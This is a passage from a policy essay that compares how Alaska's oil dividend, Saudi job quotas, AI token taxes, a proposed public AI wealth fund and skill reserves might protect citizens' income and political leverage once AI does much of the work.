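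The dividend has not stopped Alaskans from working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Feinberg and Kuehn, whom they cite, found that Alaskans worked fewer hours when their dividends were larger. Both findings could be right. People spend the money locally, which creates jobs, and a comparison among Alaskans would miss that effect. But an average family received only about $3,900 a year, so Alaska can't show what people would do with a dividend they could live on.

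The dividend also seems to make people more politically active. It arrives about a month before election day, and James, Rivera and Smith (2022) found that a 10% larger payment raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young people, poor people and racial minorities. This counts against the idea that unearned income makes people passive.

Voters defended the dividend at first. In 1999 the governor and most of the legislature wanted to use some of the fund's earnings for public services, according to Reuters, but 83% of voters said no in an advisory vote, as Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures* records. Politicians then followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, cutting the dividend to $1,022. Three current and former legislators sued. Winfree (2017), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Wielechowski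 v. State of Alaska*, explained that the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. The dividend needs approval in the budget each year, and the governor can veto it.

*The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (KMXT, 2025) reports that the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation. The plan that voters rejected in 1999 had promised about $1,340, growing with the fund (Ballotpedia, *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*), though a later legislature might have broken that promise too. The 2026 payment was $1,200. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) that the formula would have given about $3,900. By that estimate, a family of four lost about $10,800, whether it was rich or poor. Alaska no longer had an income tax, which would have taken more from the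 rich.

Alaskans could vote, and lawmakers did approve larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). But residents had nothing to withhold as leverage, the way striking workers withhold labor. Refusing their dividends would have saved the state money. A dividend can therefore secure people's income for decades without giving them the power to defend it. The fund's principal, which the constitution protects, has survived. Writing the dividend into the constitution would also have helped, but only as long as courts could enforce it.

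### Saudi jobs and Saudi taxes

Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, launched in 2016, is the largest attempt in the Gulf to move citizens into private work. The government makes companies employ a minimum share of Saudis, subsidises some of their wages and has lifted many restrictions on women's work. Unemployment among citizens fell from about 12% in 2016 to 7%, the plan's original target for 2030, at the end of 2024. The share of Saudi women working or looking for work rose from under 20% to about 36%.

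Saudi Arabia also introduced a 5% VAT in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020. Oil's share of state revenue fell from nearly 90% in 2014 to about 60% in 2024, partly because oil was cheaper. Many of the new private jobs still depend on state projects funded by oil. The country has gained skills and some ability to tax, but it still has no elected parliament. VAT may not lead people to demand one, because the tax is hidden in prices. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in 2028, but only the richest 1% or so will pay it.

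Saudis could move into private jobs because companies were already employing foreigners to do them. If machines did the work, a quota would force companies to hire people they didn't need. That could still preserve skills, but at a much higher cost.

### A tax on AI use

AI companies usually bill developers by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to that bill, which the customer's country would collect. Since an AI company could misreport its tokens, the cloud company that runs the model would check the count from outside. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from inside. Rates would vary by language, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

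Some cloud companies also develop AI, so they would be checking themselves. Irwin and colleagues would hold these companies to the same rules, but that doesn't remove the conflict of interest. They also say that taxing firms that run a model on their own machines is an unsolved problem, because these firms receive no bill that could be taxed. They accept that the tax might discourage innovation and that countries with leading AI companies could block it.

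The tax could still strengthen an institution. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments struggle to hire experts to oversee AI because private companies pay more, and that taxes on AI could pay for these experts. The tax office would also learn how to measure AI use.

Taxing spending on AI services would give ordinary people hardly any leverage over the government. Suppose the government pays everyone $20,000 a year out of its AI revenue, and each person spends $2,000 of it on AI services with a 10% tax. Someone who boycotted those services would cost the government $200 a year, but the government could respond by withholding that person's $20,000.

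### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public own half of each of the country's largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax, in shares, into a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% a year would give every American just over $1,000. The bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could block decisions they thought harmed the public.

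The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that the fund can't keep paying people without losing influence. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits, so their dividends are far below 5%. The fund would have to sell shares to pay people, and would lose votes with each sale. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The commissioners could instead vote for larger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to spend on competing with rivals. Cameron also expects that seizing half of the companies, with the stated aim of being able to slow them down, would push their value well below the level on which the $7 trillion estimate is based. That seems likely, though a fund worth half as much would still be very large.

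Public ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. Zuckerman warns that a fund may lead the government to protect AI companies from regulation and competition, because it would lose money if they did badly. Recipients might want to protect these companies too, since a family of four would get $4,000 a year from AI profits.

The fund would also give the state control of much of the AI rent. Oil likewise began to protect autocrats only after their governments took the rent from foreign companies. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Those checks should work as long as Congress functions, but a president who had cancelled an election could ignore them and would then control half the votes in every large AI company.

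For recovery, the fund has the opposite weakness to Norway's. All its shares would be in AI companies, so if AI failed, people could lose their dividends just as they lost the goods and services that AI provided.

### Giving people AI of their own

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of computing power instead of cash, which they could use, sell or give away. This would let someone without money run an AI business, but the hardware would still be in a company's data centre, and the company could switch it off.

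Drago and Laine want to spread AI more deeply than that. At first, developers would concentrate on tools that people direct rather than systems that replace people, and small firms would train models on their own local knowledge. States and companies would then need people for longer, and more people would have time to acquire property in the AI economy. Later, each person would have AI agents that followed their wishes and earned them an income. The law would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards.

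They admit that making people more productive is not a permanent solution. In April 2025 they expected people to keep an edge over AI for at least a few years, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling only every seven months. METR, the source of that figure, reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If developers wait for customers to demand tools instead of replacements, people may already have lost their edge by then.

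Ownership might last longer than employment, but people can lose it too. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little, and a few businessmen soon owned much of the country's industry. Alaskans can't lose their dividends this way because they can't sell the right to future payments. A similar ban on selling AI shares would keep ownership spread out, though it would also stop people from using the shares to raise money to start a business.

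A home computer would protect people better than a share in a distant data centre, since it could keep working when the data centre failed. But it would probably earn less, because large data centres run AI more cheaply. Home computers may therefore be more useful as a backup than as a source of income.

Drago and Laine also propose strengthening democracy directly by tightening rules on campaign money and corruption, making courts and legislatures fast enough to check a president who uses AI, and building AI tools that show which companies lobbied for a bill. They support public stakes in automated companies, with direct payments to citizens, but doubt that laws alone would last once people had lost their economic value. Alaska's experience supports that doubt, since the state followed its dividend formula for more than thirty years but stopped following it when money ran short. Drago and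 Laine also want to prevent AI-assisted attacks and pandemics, because governments might respond to a disaster by centralizing control of AI.

### Practice and reserves

In December 2015, hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

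A country living on AI provision could require the same readiness. Grid engineers, pharmacists and dairy workers would do their jobs without AI for a few days each year, and inspectors would check that the manual controls still worked. Practice should include finding faults, since that skill seems to fade faster than routine handling. Where the AI is safer than the people, switching it off could do harm. A hospital that did so for a day might miss a cancer, so doctors would do better to practise on simulated patients or old scans.

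A country may want to pay for skills it hopes never to need, just as people buy fire insurance, even though economists have good reason to call unnecessary work wasteful. If a machine does a job for $10,000 a year and a person costs $50,000, employing the person costs an extra $40,000 that could have paid for medicine.

Suppose a country of five million keeps 10,000 trained people in reserve at $60,000 a year each. That costs $600 million a year, or $120 per resident. If there is a 1% chance each year of an outage that would do $100 billion of damage, and the reserve would prevent 70% of it, the reserve prevents an average of $700 million of damage a year. If the chance is 0.5%, the average is only $350 million, and the country would pay $250 million a year more than that to avoid a disaster it might not survive. Part-time reservists who trained for 20 of the year's 240 working days would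 cost only about $50 million, though they might be less ready.

This argument justifies preserving the skills that keep people alive and supplied during an outage, but not keeping every accountant and translator or creating office jobs that teach no useful skills.

### A tax the government doesn't need

A government with plenty of AI revenue could keep a small income tax on nearly everyone and return the money in equal shares. A 5% tax on an average income of $40,000 would raise $2,000 per person, so someone with an average income would get back exactly what they paid. The tax would discourage a little work and waste some time on paperwork. But the country would keep an up-to-date register of taxpayers, trained inspectors and the habit of paying. If AI revenue failed, the government could raise the rate within weeks, whereas Alaska would have to rebuild a tax system first.

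People might also watch the government more closely if they received a tax bill every year, although the evidence for this is mixed. Refusing to pay would give them little power, because the government wouldn't need the money and, if most of their income came from the state, could deduct the tax before paying them. This tax would therefore protect well against a loss of revenue but do little to stop a president from cancelling elections.

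Reserve staff might even help such a president. Chávez survived the oil strike partly by bringing back retired workers, and a president with 10,000 reservists could use them against technicians who had shut down the AI supply in protest. If towns and professional associations commanded the reservists instead, they would be harder to use against a strike, but also slower to organise when the power failed.
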